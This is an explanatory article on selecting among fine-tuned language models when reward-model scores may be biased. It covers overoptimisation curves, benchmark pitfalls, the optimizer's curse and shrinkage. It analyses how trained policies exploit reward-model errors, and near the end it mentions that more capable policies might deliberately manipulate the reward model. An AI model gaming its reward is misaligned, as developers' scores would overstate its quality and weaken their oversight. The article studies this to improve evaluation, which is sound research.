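# Choosing Among Fine-Tuned Models When the Reward Model May Be Wrong

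## What is being chosen, and what the scores measure

Fine-tuning takes a language model that has already learned to predict text from a large corpus and trains it further to answer people the way its developer wants. Developers usually repeat this training with different settings and save copies along the way, so they end up with several finished models and must choose one to deploy. Having people compare thousands of answers from each model would be slow and expensive, so developers leave much of the comparison to a reward model, a second network trained on people's past choices to score each response. The model with the highest average score ranks first. How much to trust that ranking depends on how the scores are produced.

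### Where the candidates come from

Researchers usually describe a language model under training as a *policy*, a rule π that gives every prompt x a probability distribution π(y | x) over possible responses y. Two different policies can give the same answer to a prompt, because each answer is a random draw from the policy's distribution. The trained policies being compared are the *candidates*. The model already in service is the *incumbent*, which stays in service unless a candidate replaces it.

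Candidates can differ by chance alone, because every training run uses random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) is an early paper on training language models from human choices. It reports that runs with different seeds but the same penalty for moving away from the starting model sometimes ended at quite different distances from it.

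Other differences are deliberate. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an account of a GPT-4o update that the company withdrew in April 2025, describes how staff test many small changes to the training process separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it for launch. The changes in that update included fresher data and a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. According to OpenAI, the choice of reward signals and their weights shapes how the model behaves, so each new weighting or data mix yields another candidate.

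A single run can also supply many candidates, because developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during training. The procedure in *PragReST* (2026) saves one at every weight update. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a search that varies the learning rate, penalty strength, training data distribution and checkpoint number all at once.

### From pairwise choices to a score

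Reward models learn mostly from comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained numerical ratings, and that comparisons were almost as useful as ratings in tests on synthetic tasks. Comparisons are still noisy, though. When the paper's own authors each picked the best of four texts, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

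The statistical model that turns such choices into scores is much older than language models. Bradley and Terry published it in 1952, and Zermelo had studied a similar one in 1929. In the version that *Nonparametric Estimation in the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2020) presents, each team in a league has a hidden strength, and the strengths of two teams determine the probability that one beats the other. For reward models, the "teams" are two responses, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x:

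$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

r(x, y) is the reward model's score for response y to prompt x, and the left-hand side is the probability that a person prefers y₁. A score gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where y⁺ is the response the person chose and y⁻ is the one they rejected.

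Unlike teams in a league, which play repeatedly, most responses occur only once. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the task therefore calls for one reward model covering all pairs of prompt and response. To score a new response, the model has to generalise from other texts, and it does this better the more the new response resembles them.

*Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) calls reward models the predominant mechanism for training on human feedback and says they are trained on millions of judgements. The main alternative is a language-model judge, a general-purpose model that grades responses by written criteria. Developers typically check such a judge against only a small set of human preferences.

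### Why only differences carry meaning

The formula depends only on the difference between two scores. Raters compare responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every response to that prompt doesn't change any predicted choice. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) writes this as r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x), where C(x) is any constant for a given prompt and can differ between prompts. Both r and r′ fit the data equally well. A score of 0.7 on its own therefore isn't a mark out of one or the probability that the response is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step wherever someone needs that probability.

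If candidates A and B answer different prompts, B may come out ahead merely because its prompts have larger constants. If both answer the same prompts, each prompt's constant cancels when one candidate's score is subtracted from the other's.

Using several reward models raises the same difficulty, since each may have different constants. A median or minimum across them is then meaningless, as Eisenstein and colleagues point out. They added a small term in training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. Ziegler and colleagues instead rescaled their reward model to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the starting model's responses. When comparing finished candidates, it is simpler to subtract the incumbent's score on the same prompt from each candidate's score, separately for each reward model. The incumbent then scores 0, and every other score is a difference from it.

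### True value and proxy score

Let q(x, y) be the quality of a response by the standard the developer cares about. The *true value* of a policy is its average quality over the prompts it will meet, whose distribution is D:

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[q(x,y)\big]$$

Replacing q with the reward model's r gives the *proxy score*, written V̂(π). To estimate it, a developer samples prompts, generates the candidate's answers, scores them and takes the mean. A language-model judge's average score is also a proxy score.

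Two quite different errors separate the estimate from the true value. One is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of prompts grows. If the gap between two candidates varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 1, then 500 prompts leave a standard error of about 0.045 and 10,000 prompts leave 0.01. The other is the reward model's own error, and no number of extra prompts removes it. Write b(π) for the average amount by which r exceeds q on a policy's responses, with both on the same scale. Then for two candidates B and C

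$$\hat V(\pi_C) - \hat V(\pi_B) = \big[V(\pi_C) - V(\pi_B)\big] + \big[b(\pi_C) - b(\pi_B)\big]$$

An error distorts the ranking when it favours one candidate over another, but not when it inflates every candidate's score equally.

A reward model can have such errors and still fit its data perfectly. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that Bradley–Terry scores can exactly represent a systematic preference for familiar formats or concise answers, although that preference is not evidence of considered quality. Sodhi and colleagues describe a reward model, trained on aesthetic comparisons of web pages, that scored one page higher for its layout although the page had broken buttons. They also found that a reward model trained on ordinary users' choices put concrete deliverables ahead of accuracy, while one trained on experts' choices put more weight on avoiding invented facts. A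 developer therefore has to define q by deciding whose judgement counts before asking whether a proxy is accurate.

### Distance from the starting model

Researchers measure how far training has moved a policy by its *KL distance*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, from the model π₀ at which training began:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

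The unit is the nat, from the natural logarithm. An unchanged policy scores 0. If fine-tuning makes a response ten times as likely, that response contributes log 10 (about 2.3 nats) multiplied by its new probability.

The KL distance matters because the reward model usually learned from responses close to the starting model's. Ziegler and colleagues reduced the reward by a multiple of this distance during training, partly to keep the policy within the range where the reward model was valid. Past a certain point, further training can raise the proxy score while the true value falls, which is called overoptimisation. But a policy has to move away from the starting model to improve, so distance alone is not a reason to reject a candidate. Eisenstein and colleagues observe that a developer wants the policy to move wherever the gain is reliable.

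A policy's output distribution can also change without any training. In *best-of-n* sampling, the model writes n responses to a prompt and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The selected responses follow a new distribution, whose KL distance from the original is at most log n − (n − 1)/n. This bound is about 1.8 nats for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64. Lambert notes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that reinforcement learning typically produces a much larger KL distance. One experiment by Ziegler and colleagues aimed at 8 nats, and by the formula best-of-n would need more than 8,000 samples per prompt to reach that distance.

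### Three uses of one reward model

The same reward model can train a policy, pick one response, or pick one finished policy. The mathematics of these uses overlaps, but evidence about one use does not automatically apply to the others.

During training, the reward model's scores guide updates to the policy's weights. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2024) describes the standard order, which is to collect human preferences, fit the reward model, and then train the policy for high reward minus a KL penalty. The policy's responses shift as it learns, and a reward model that stays fixed becomes less accurate on them. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) used nine reward models to train nine versions of the same 8-billion-parameter model, which human voters then compared. The version trained with InternLM2-7B-Reward reached a rating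 of 1204, while the one trained with the far larger Nemotron-4-340B-Reward reached 1172. The experiment measures how useful each reward model is for training, but doesn't test whether any of them could have ranked the nine resulting models.

Best-of-n is the standard example of picking one response. The reward model compares a few answers to a single prompt without changing any weights, so one badly overrated answer is enough to produce a bad output.

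A developer choosing among finished policies scores each one over hundreds or thousands of prompts and keeps the one with the highest mean. The reward model's isolated errors largely cancel in the mean, but if it overrates a habit that one candidate shows on most prompts, that error remains as b(π). Candidates have often had the chance to learn such habits, because the signal that ranks them also trained them. *PragReST* explicitly uses its training reward, computed on fresh prompts, as its selection score. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* likewise picks its chat checkpoints chiefly by their mean score from a reward model, ArmoRM, on validation prompts, and also checks a length-controlled version of the score.

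Most experiments on faulty reward models concern training or best-of-n. The largest direct test of ranking whole systems is *JuStRank* (Gera, Boni and colleagues, 2024), in which 48 automatic judges, eight of them reward models, scored the responses of 63 systems to 500 prompts. The study compared each judge's ranking of the systems with one from human votes, using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of systems and 0 when they agree on half. The best reward model reached 0.82, which means it agreed with the human ranking on roughly 91% of pairs. Judges that were good at judging single responses were not always good at ranking systems. Gera and colleagues explain that a judge can make few mistakes overall and still misplace a system if those mistakes all favour that system.

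Newer evidence is less reassuring. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, gave five current language-model judges the same 4,000 human-voted comparisons among nine systems. Tau with the human ranking ranged from 0.17 to 0.89, depending on the judge. Even with up to 100 verdicts per pair, three of the five judges failed to reliably reproduce the human result on at least a quarter of the pairs where human votes clearly favored one system. Nine systems is a small sample, and none of these judges was a dedicated reward model. Both studies also compared systems from different developers, and neither set out to test the harder case of sibling candidates trained against the scorer that ranks them.

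### An invented example

Suppose a developer has three candidates, A, B and C, all trained from the same starting model. C has moved furthest from it and A least. Five reward models, trained for the same task, score every candidate on the same prompts, and the developer subtracts the incumbent's score from each candidate's score. Using several reward models gives a rough idea of how uncertain the scores are. All the numbers in this example are invented.

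| Policy | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 | Reward model 3 | Reward model 4 | Reward model 5 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.0255 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.0914 |
| C | 1.10 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.376 |

All five reward models score every candidate above the incumbent and B above A. Reward models 1, 2 and 4 rank C first, ahead of B by 0.19 to 0.40, but reward models 3 and 5 rank it last among the candidates. C's mean lead over B is 0.10, which under the formula would correspond to a preference for C of about 52.5% if the gap were the same on every prompt.

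Ranking by the mean picks C, but the averages don't show whether that is the right choice. C may be the best of the three, or it may have learned, while moving furthest from the starting model, a behavior that three of the five reward models overrate.

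## How reward models fail away from their training data

Part of Candidate C's score in the invented example may come from a habit that most of the reward models overrate. How much this should worry a developer depends on where the errors come from, because only some errors change a ranking.

*Label noise* comes from raters, who often disagree when comparing the same two responses. Each recorded choice is therefore partly due to chance. The resulting errors raise some scores and lower others, and they shrink as raters label more responses of the same kind.

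A *constant bias* inflates every candidate's score by the same amount, so it doesn't change the ranking. For example, a reward model might add half a point for a friendly opening that all the candidates use.

*Off-distribution error* is a reward model's error on prompts and responses unlike those it was trained on. A reward model can have almost no error on the labelled data but a large error on one candidate's responses, which can reverse a ranking. Collecting more labels of the same kind does little to reduce this error. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers even after the extra text stops helping. It then scores a candidate that writes at ordinary length fairly but inflates the score of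 one that has learned to write very long answers.

### How training finds the errors

A reward model's data usually come from the starting model or from models close to it. Training then changes what the policy writes, always in the direction of higher scores. When developers maximise the reward minus a KL penalty, the ideal end point has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\lambda}}{Z(x)}$$

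Here λ is the strength of the penalty and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula multiplies each response's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's score. *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that developers fit the reward model on the starting model's responses, but the trained policy's value depends on an exponentially weighted version of them. If the reward model overrates a response, that error increases the response's weight.

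An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 1% of the starting model's responses share an overconfident style. Their true value is 1 point lower than that of the other responses, but the reward model scores them 3 points higher. With λ = 0.5, training multiplies their odds by e⁶, or about 400, which raises their share of the output from 1% to 80%. The average score rises by 2.4 points, while the average true value falls by 0.8. The KL distance is only 3.2 nats, about the same as for best-of-64 sampling.

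Developers normally check a reward model by its *held-out accuracy*, how often it prefers the right response in labelled pairs it was not trained on. In the invented case, only about 2% of pairs drawn from the starting model contain exactly one response in the bad style. The error therefore lowers accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points, which is easy to overlook.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, calls this mismatch the reward-model generalisation gap, defined as the difference between how well the model predicts preferences on its training distribution and on the optimised policy's. Public benchmarks have the same weakness because they use fixed sets of responses. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy measured on these sets may mislead when the policy's own outputs differ substantially from them.

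A reward can stay accurate as the policy drifts, at least in a short run on questions with definite answers. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) provides good evidence for this. It reports on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, trained against a language-model judge on problems with an answer key, which made it possible to check the reward on all 25,600 samples that the policy produced in a run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so on average the judge never overrated the policy's answers.

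A policy can improve early in a training run and then get worse as training continues. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a policy trained on medical prompts, with rubrics (written grading criteria) as the reward. For about 240 steps, its proxy score rose along with its score on a separate health benchmark. The benchmark score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the proxy score climbed to 72%. By step 600, the policy was worse than at step 240. A developer choosing among these checkpoints by proxy score would have missed the best one. In a parallel run on science questions, the benchmark score fell 22 points from its peak.

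### The overoptimisation curve

Researchers had often seen this rise and fall before Gao and colleagues measured it systematically in 2022. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model, the *gold reward model*, in place of human judgement. They labelled 100,000 pairs of responses by marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning, and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from its starting point.

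With d for the square root of the KL distance and R for the gain in gold score, two simple formulas fitted the results:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

α sets how fast the gold score rises at first and β how strongly it bends back down. Both differ between the two methods, and β also changes with the size of the proxy. For best-of-n, α changes with proxy size too, but for reinforcement learning a single value of α fitted proxies of every size. The authors found the formulas by trying out several forms, which makes a good fit less impressive than it would otherwise be. But they settled on the best-of-n formula with data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

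Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R^* = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

and the whole gain is gone at d = α/β, which is twice as far in d and four times as far in nats. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R^* = \beta d^*$$

and the gain is gone at d = exp(α/β), about 7.4 times the peak's KL distance.

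Take invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n:

| d | KL distance (nats) | Samples per prompt (n) | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | about 22,000 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | 0 |

With these values, the gain from best-of-n sampling keeps rising up to about 1,400 samples per prompt, so best-of-16 or best-of-64 would stop well short of the peak. Reinforcement learning moves policies much further. If α = 1 and β = 0.4 in its formula, the gain peaks at d ≈ 4.5, or 20 nats, and falls to zero at about 148 nats.

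The proxy score has no such peak, and in the experiments it eventually grew roughly in proportion to d. If two candidates lay at d = 2 and d = 4 on the curve in the table, the proxy would therefore give the higher score to the one at d = 4, although its gain is 0.8 and the gain at d = 2 is 1.2.

The two methods' coefficients are not interchangeable. Putting α = 1 and β = 0.2 into the reinforcement-learning formula would place the peak at almost 3,000 nats. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across methods. Some changes to a policy add distance without affecting either score, while a small, targeted change can alter its behaviour a great deal. So if candidates come from different training methods, a developer can't assume that the one with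 the largest KL distance is the most overoptimised.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they degraded less under optimisation. More training data helped too, although proxies with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size made surprisingly little difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion.

Gao and colleagues attribute the downturn mainly to off-distribution error, because noise alone explains it poorly. If the proxy's errors were normally distributed and independent of a normally distributed true quality, picking responses with higher proxy scores would still raise true quality, though by less than the increase in proxy score, because of regression to the mean.

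Their formula also suggests how much fresh labels could help. Suppose a developer retrains the reward model at regular intervals on the current policy's responses, so that each of k reward models covers only a distance of d/k. Adding up the k stages gives

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

With β = 0.4 and four stages, the extra gain is about 0.55 for each unit of d. This is a calculation that assumes α and β stay the same after every update, and the paper doesn't test it.

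Policies can overoptimise even without a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization and similar methods train a policy directly on the comparisons, which leaves the reward model implicit in the policy's probabilities. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarisation models of three sizes with three such methods and seven penalty strengths. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. Quality rose and then fell as KL distance increased. Models with a weak penalty often performed best after a quarter of the training data. Gao's reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results well, but a quadratic curve in d fitted them about equally well, so the exact shape of the decline remains uncertain. The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters,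 deteriorated soonest and relied most on response length.

### How far a set of comparisons can take a policy

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a deliberately simple model. The quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes a random fraction p of all responses relevant, so a larger p means that comparisons collected for one prompt are more useful for others. The developer has M comparisons and may move the policy by at most K nats. Whatever method the developer uses, the average gain Δ over the starting policy then obeys

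$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The proof gives two upper bounds on the gain, the first from the KL budget. A starting policy whose choices are independent of quality picks responses of average quality. Shifting that policy by a KL divergence of K nats can raise expected quality by at most K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, and minimizing over t gives σ√(2K).

The other ceiling comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The developer has no information about any other response, so all the others look average. Even someone who knew which of the compared responses was best could only pick the maximum of about 2pM normal draws, which has an expected value of at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The policy can't exceed either ceiling, so the lower one applies. The paper also gives an example of a dataset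 and a proxy that come within a constant factor of the bound, which shows that the formula has the right general shape.

The two ceilings meet at K = log(1 + 2pM), and in this model the comparisons can't support any gain beyond that distance. The distance grows logarithmically with the amount of data, so doubling M adds at most log 2, or about 0.7 nats. If p = 0.01, 300,000 comparisons support a distance of 8.7 nats and a gain of at most 4.17σ. Another 300,000 raise these figures to 9.4 nats and 4.33σ, which is 4% more gain for twice the labelling cost.

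To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. They drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts from a fixed model and used each proxy to select among them, either by best-of-n or by weighting them exponentially by proxy score. For each proxy they recorded the highest gold score reached at any selection strength, and checked how this peak grew with M.

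For the smallest proxy under best-of-n, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Data clearly have strongly diminishing returns here, but the exact formula is less certain. Log M without the square root explained 99.0%, and the paper's test couldn't distinguish the two for this proxy. The test favoured the square root for the two larger proxies when the labels were noiseless. With realistic noise, which changed about a third of the labels, the square-root curve explained less of the variation, between 94.7% and 96.3%.

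The bound gives a developer comparing candidates reason to doubt large proxy gains at large distances. It does not show when the true value starts to fall, because the ceiling is flat beyond the useful distance. It also assumes that nothing is known about responses outside the comparisons, whereas a real reward model can judge new texts partly from what it learned about language before it was trained on comparisons. The experiment only selected among one fixed model's responses, so it did not test trained policies, which reach the largest distances.

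### What a gold reward model leaves out

A gold reward model makes thousands of measurements practical, but they only measure how far one network's scores diverge from another's. The main omission, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge, is that raters can prefer an answer that only appears to do what they wanted, and a reward model that copies their choices will copy the mistake. This mistake can't show up in a synthetic experiment because the gold score is correct by definition.

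The results may also be too optimistic because the proxy and gold models are similar. Gao and colleagues used the GPT-3 architecture for both, and they note that correlation between reward models might keep their results from transferring to real settings. If both models overrate the same unusual response, that response counts as a success in the experiment. Aouad and colleagues reduced this risk by using a gold model from the Llama family and proxies from the Qwen family, but models from different developers can still share errors.

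The curves' coefficients also depend on the particular models and data, so a developer can't look up α and β to find where a new candidate stands. Estimating them would take trusted judgements at several distances, and those judgements would already show which candidate is better. Gao et al. warn that their scaling laws may break down for policies that can deliberately manipulate the reward model, which the policies they studied were too weak to do.

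### Benchmark scores and the decisions they support

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, but accuracy is a weak guide to how well a policy trained with that model will perform. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a weak positive correlation between accuracy and policy performance, and reward models with similar accuracy led to quite different policies. Rafailov and colleagues saw no relationship between the two among models of the same size in their experiments. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, observe that better evaluation of reward models has not brought a matching improvement in their usefulness for training.

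The test pairs are part of the problem. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) studied 14 reward models on mathematics problems, where answers can be checked without another reward model. For each model, they drew up to 1,024 answers per problem and plotted the proxy score and true accuracy of the selected answer against d. They defined the degree of overoptimisation, γ, as the area between the two curves divided by the area under the accuracy curve. A γ near 0 means the proxy score closely tracked true accuracy.

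They then tried 16 designs for a benchmark that takes little compute and checked how well its scores predicted γ. One was the design that RewardBench, a popular benchmark, uses for mathematics, in which people wrote the correct solutions and a version of GPT-4 wrote the wrong ones. Scores from this design explained only 3% of the variation in γ for one of the two policies tested. The human solutions averaged 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so a reward model could tell right answers from wrong ones partly by length. When a range of language models wrote both the right and the wrong answers, with three of each per problem, the scores explained 94%.

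A low γ was also associated with better results, both under best-of-64 sampling and after reinforcement learning. The best-of-64 association is partly true by construction, because γ comes from the same kind of sampling. The reinforcement learning result is more informative, with γ explaining over 70% of the variation. However, the benchmark design that best predicted γ was not the one that best predicted how trained policies performed. The practical lesson is to test the reward model on the candidates' own answers, since those are the answers it has to compare.

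Correlations with human scores can be equally misleading. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all responses, the judge's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference labels, which many teams would accept. But picking the highest-scoring response to each prompt achieved only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect choices would have achieved.

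Most of the agreement between the judge's scores and the reference labels came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing between two answers to the same prompt. These differences accounted for about three quarters of the variation in the judge's scores and four fifths of the variation in the labels. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation between scores and labels was only 0.27. The judge also used about 20 distinct scores, so two thirds of the pairs were ties. In a separate test with two responses per prompt, the share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21% to 61% when Landesberg asked the judge to compare the responses directly.

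This failure is less serious when a developer ranks finished models by their average scores on the same prompts, because prompt differences and isolated errors largely cancel. Landesberg therefore considers overall agreement often appropriate for comparing whole models, but sees the main remaining risk as judge bias, which a high correlation can't rule out.

Another of Landesberg's results does apply to finished models. Adding deliberately bad responses to the test raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although the judge was no better at telling similar responses apart. Candidates from the same starting model are usually similar, so a developer should check the scorer on pairs of them. Testing it on a wide mix of strong and weak systems would make it look better than it is.

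### Why low average error does not guarantee a good choice

A short calculation shows how far held-out error can limit the damage. Suppose the proxy ranks C above B although B is truly better. The *regret* is the true value lost by choosing C. Since C has the higher proxy score, the regret can't be larger than the difference between the two candidates' average errors:

$$V(\pi_B) - V(\pi_C) \le b(\pi_C) - b(\pi_B)$$

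Let μ be the distribution of the labelled responses, e = r − q the reward model's error on a response, and w = π/μ how many times more often the candidate produces that response than it occurs in the labelled data. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

$$|b(\pi)| = \big|\mathbb{E}_\mu[w\,e]\big| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[w^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_\mu[e^2]}$$

The second square root is the typical error on data like the training data. A developer can estimate it from accurately labelled held-out responses. The first equals 1 if the candidate writes exactly like the labelled data, and grows as the candidate's responses become less like that data.

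In the earlier example of the overconfident style, the typical error is 0.4 and the first factor is about 8, so the average error can be at most 3.2 points. The trained policy's average error is 3.2, so the worst case can occur. In the running example, candidate C leads B by only 0.10, so an error much smaller than 3.2 would be enough to reverse their order.

If a candidate produces responses that never occur in the labelled data, w is infinite for them and the held-out error puts no limit on the regret. In a related result from 2023, summarised by Aouad and colleagues, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved that a policy trained on a reward model's plain estimates can fail even when the model converges to the right answer as data accumulate. They also proved that a policy trained on deliberately pessimistic estimates succeeds if the labelled data overlap sufficiently with what a good policy would produce.

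## Why the highest-scoring candidate tends to disappoint

A ranking can mislead even when the scorer has no systematic errors. Suppose each candidate's score is sometimes a little too high and sometimes a little too low, but right on average. The developer keeps the candidate with the highest score, and a score is more likely to be the highest when its error is positive. The winner's true value is therefore usually lower than its score.

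This effect is called the *optimizer's curse*. Smith and Winkler (2006) studied it in *The Optimizer's Curse* for business decisions, where analysts estimate the value of several options and recommend the one with the highest estimate. Many authors call it the winner's curse, a term from auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize's value.

### How large the overstatement is

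Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let s be the candidate with the highest score and let ∗ be the truly best one. Then

$$\hat V(\pi_s) - V(\pi_s) \;\ge\; \hat V(\pi_s) - V(\pi_*) \;\ge\; \hat V(\pi_*) - V(\pi_*)$$

The first step holds because no candidate's true value exceeds V(π∗), and the second because no score exceeds that of s. If each score is right on average, the right-hand side averages zero, so the winner's overstatement on the left averages at least zero.

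The expected overstatement is easiest to calculate when all n candidates are equally good and their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ. It is then κσ, where κ is the average value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution.

| Number of candidates | κ | Overstatement if σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.15 |
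| 30 | 2.04 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.25 |

The winner's score overstates its true value most when the candidates are equally good, but then the choice does no harm because any of them would have done as well. The overstatement is smaller when the candidates differ. Smith and Winkler simulated three options whose true values were equally spaced. With a gap of one σ between neighbours, the best option won 73% of the time and the winner's overstatement averaged 0.54σ. With a gap of two σ, the best option won 92% of the time and the overstatement averaged 0.21σ. These overstatements come from their 2007 correction, which replaced much smaller ones (0.22σ and 0.05σ) after a reader found an error in the simulation.

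The effect is also smaller when candidates share errors. Suppose two equally good candidates each have a score that is one point too high or one point too low, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, the winner's score is too high 75% of the time, and the average overstatement is half a point. If the errors always match, the average overstatement is zero. This is another reason to score all candidates on the same prompts, since an unusually easy set then raises every score together.

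Requiring a candidate to beat the incumbent also selects for luck, even when there is only one candidate. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) work out the case of a single candidate that is truly worse than the incumbent by one standard deviation of the error in its measured gain. The candidate has a 16% chance of appearing better. If the standard deviation is 0.1, the measured gain in those cases exceeds the true gain by about 0.15 on average.

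### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each score as noisy evidence and combine it with what the developer expected beforehand. Suppose the true values of candidates from this kind of training follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, called the prior, and each score adds a normal error with standard deviation σ. The best estimate of a candidate's true value is then

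$$\mathbb{E}\big[V \mid \hat V\big] = m + \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}\,\big(\hat V - m\big)$$

This adjustment is called *shrinkage* because it pulls every score towards the prior mean. An exact score (σ = 0) keeps its value, while a very noisy one moves almost all the way to m. *Bayesian Inference*, a page of course notes, derives the general formula, which averages the prior mean and the data, each weighted by one over its variance.

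In the running example, suppose earlier candidates gained 0.3 over their incumbents on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. Taking the spread of the five reward models as the error gives:

| Candidate | Mean score | σ | Weight on the score | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.0255 | 0.98 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.0914 | 0.83 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.376 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

C drops from first place to last and B takes the lead. The adjusted figures are the most accurate estimates under the stated assumptions, without the extra penalty for uncertainty that a cautious rule would subtract. Under the same assumptions, there is still about a one-in-five chance that C's true value exceeds B's.

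The order changes only because the candidates' errors differ in size. If σ were the same for all of them, every score would shrink by the same proportion and C would stay first. A reader's comment on the essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with an estimate of its contents. One box has a reliable label of 50. The other nine have very unreliable labels, the highest of which is 60. All nine turn out to hold 45 coins, so the box with the highest label is worse than the one reliably labelled 50. A comment in the forum discussion *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* cites a 2012 paper by Denrell and Liu for the general point that the top estimate can predictably be the wrong choice when reliability varies enough between options. This applies to fine-tuned candidates if the one that has moved furthest from the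 starting model also has the least reliable score, as C does.

The calculation needs several assumptions:

- The candidates' true values follow the stated prior.
- The errors are normal, average zero, and are independent of one another and of the true values.
- The spread of the reward models measures the error correctly.

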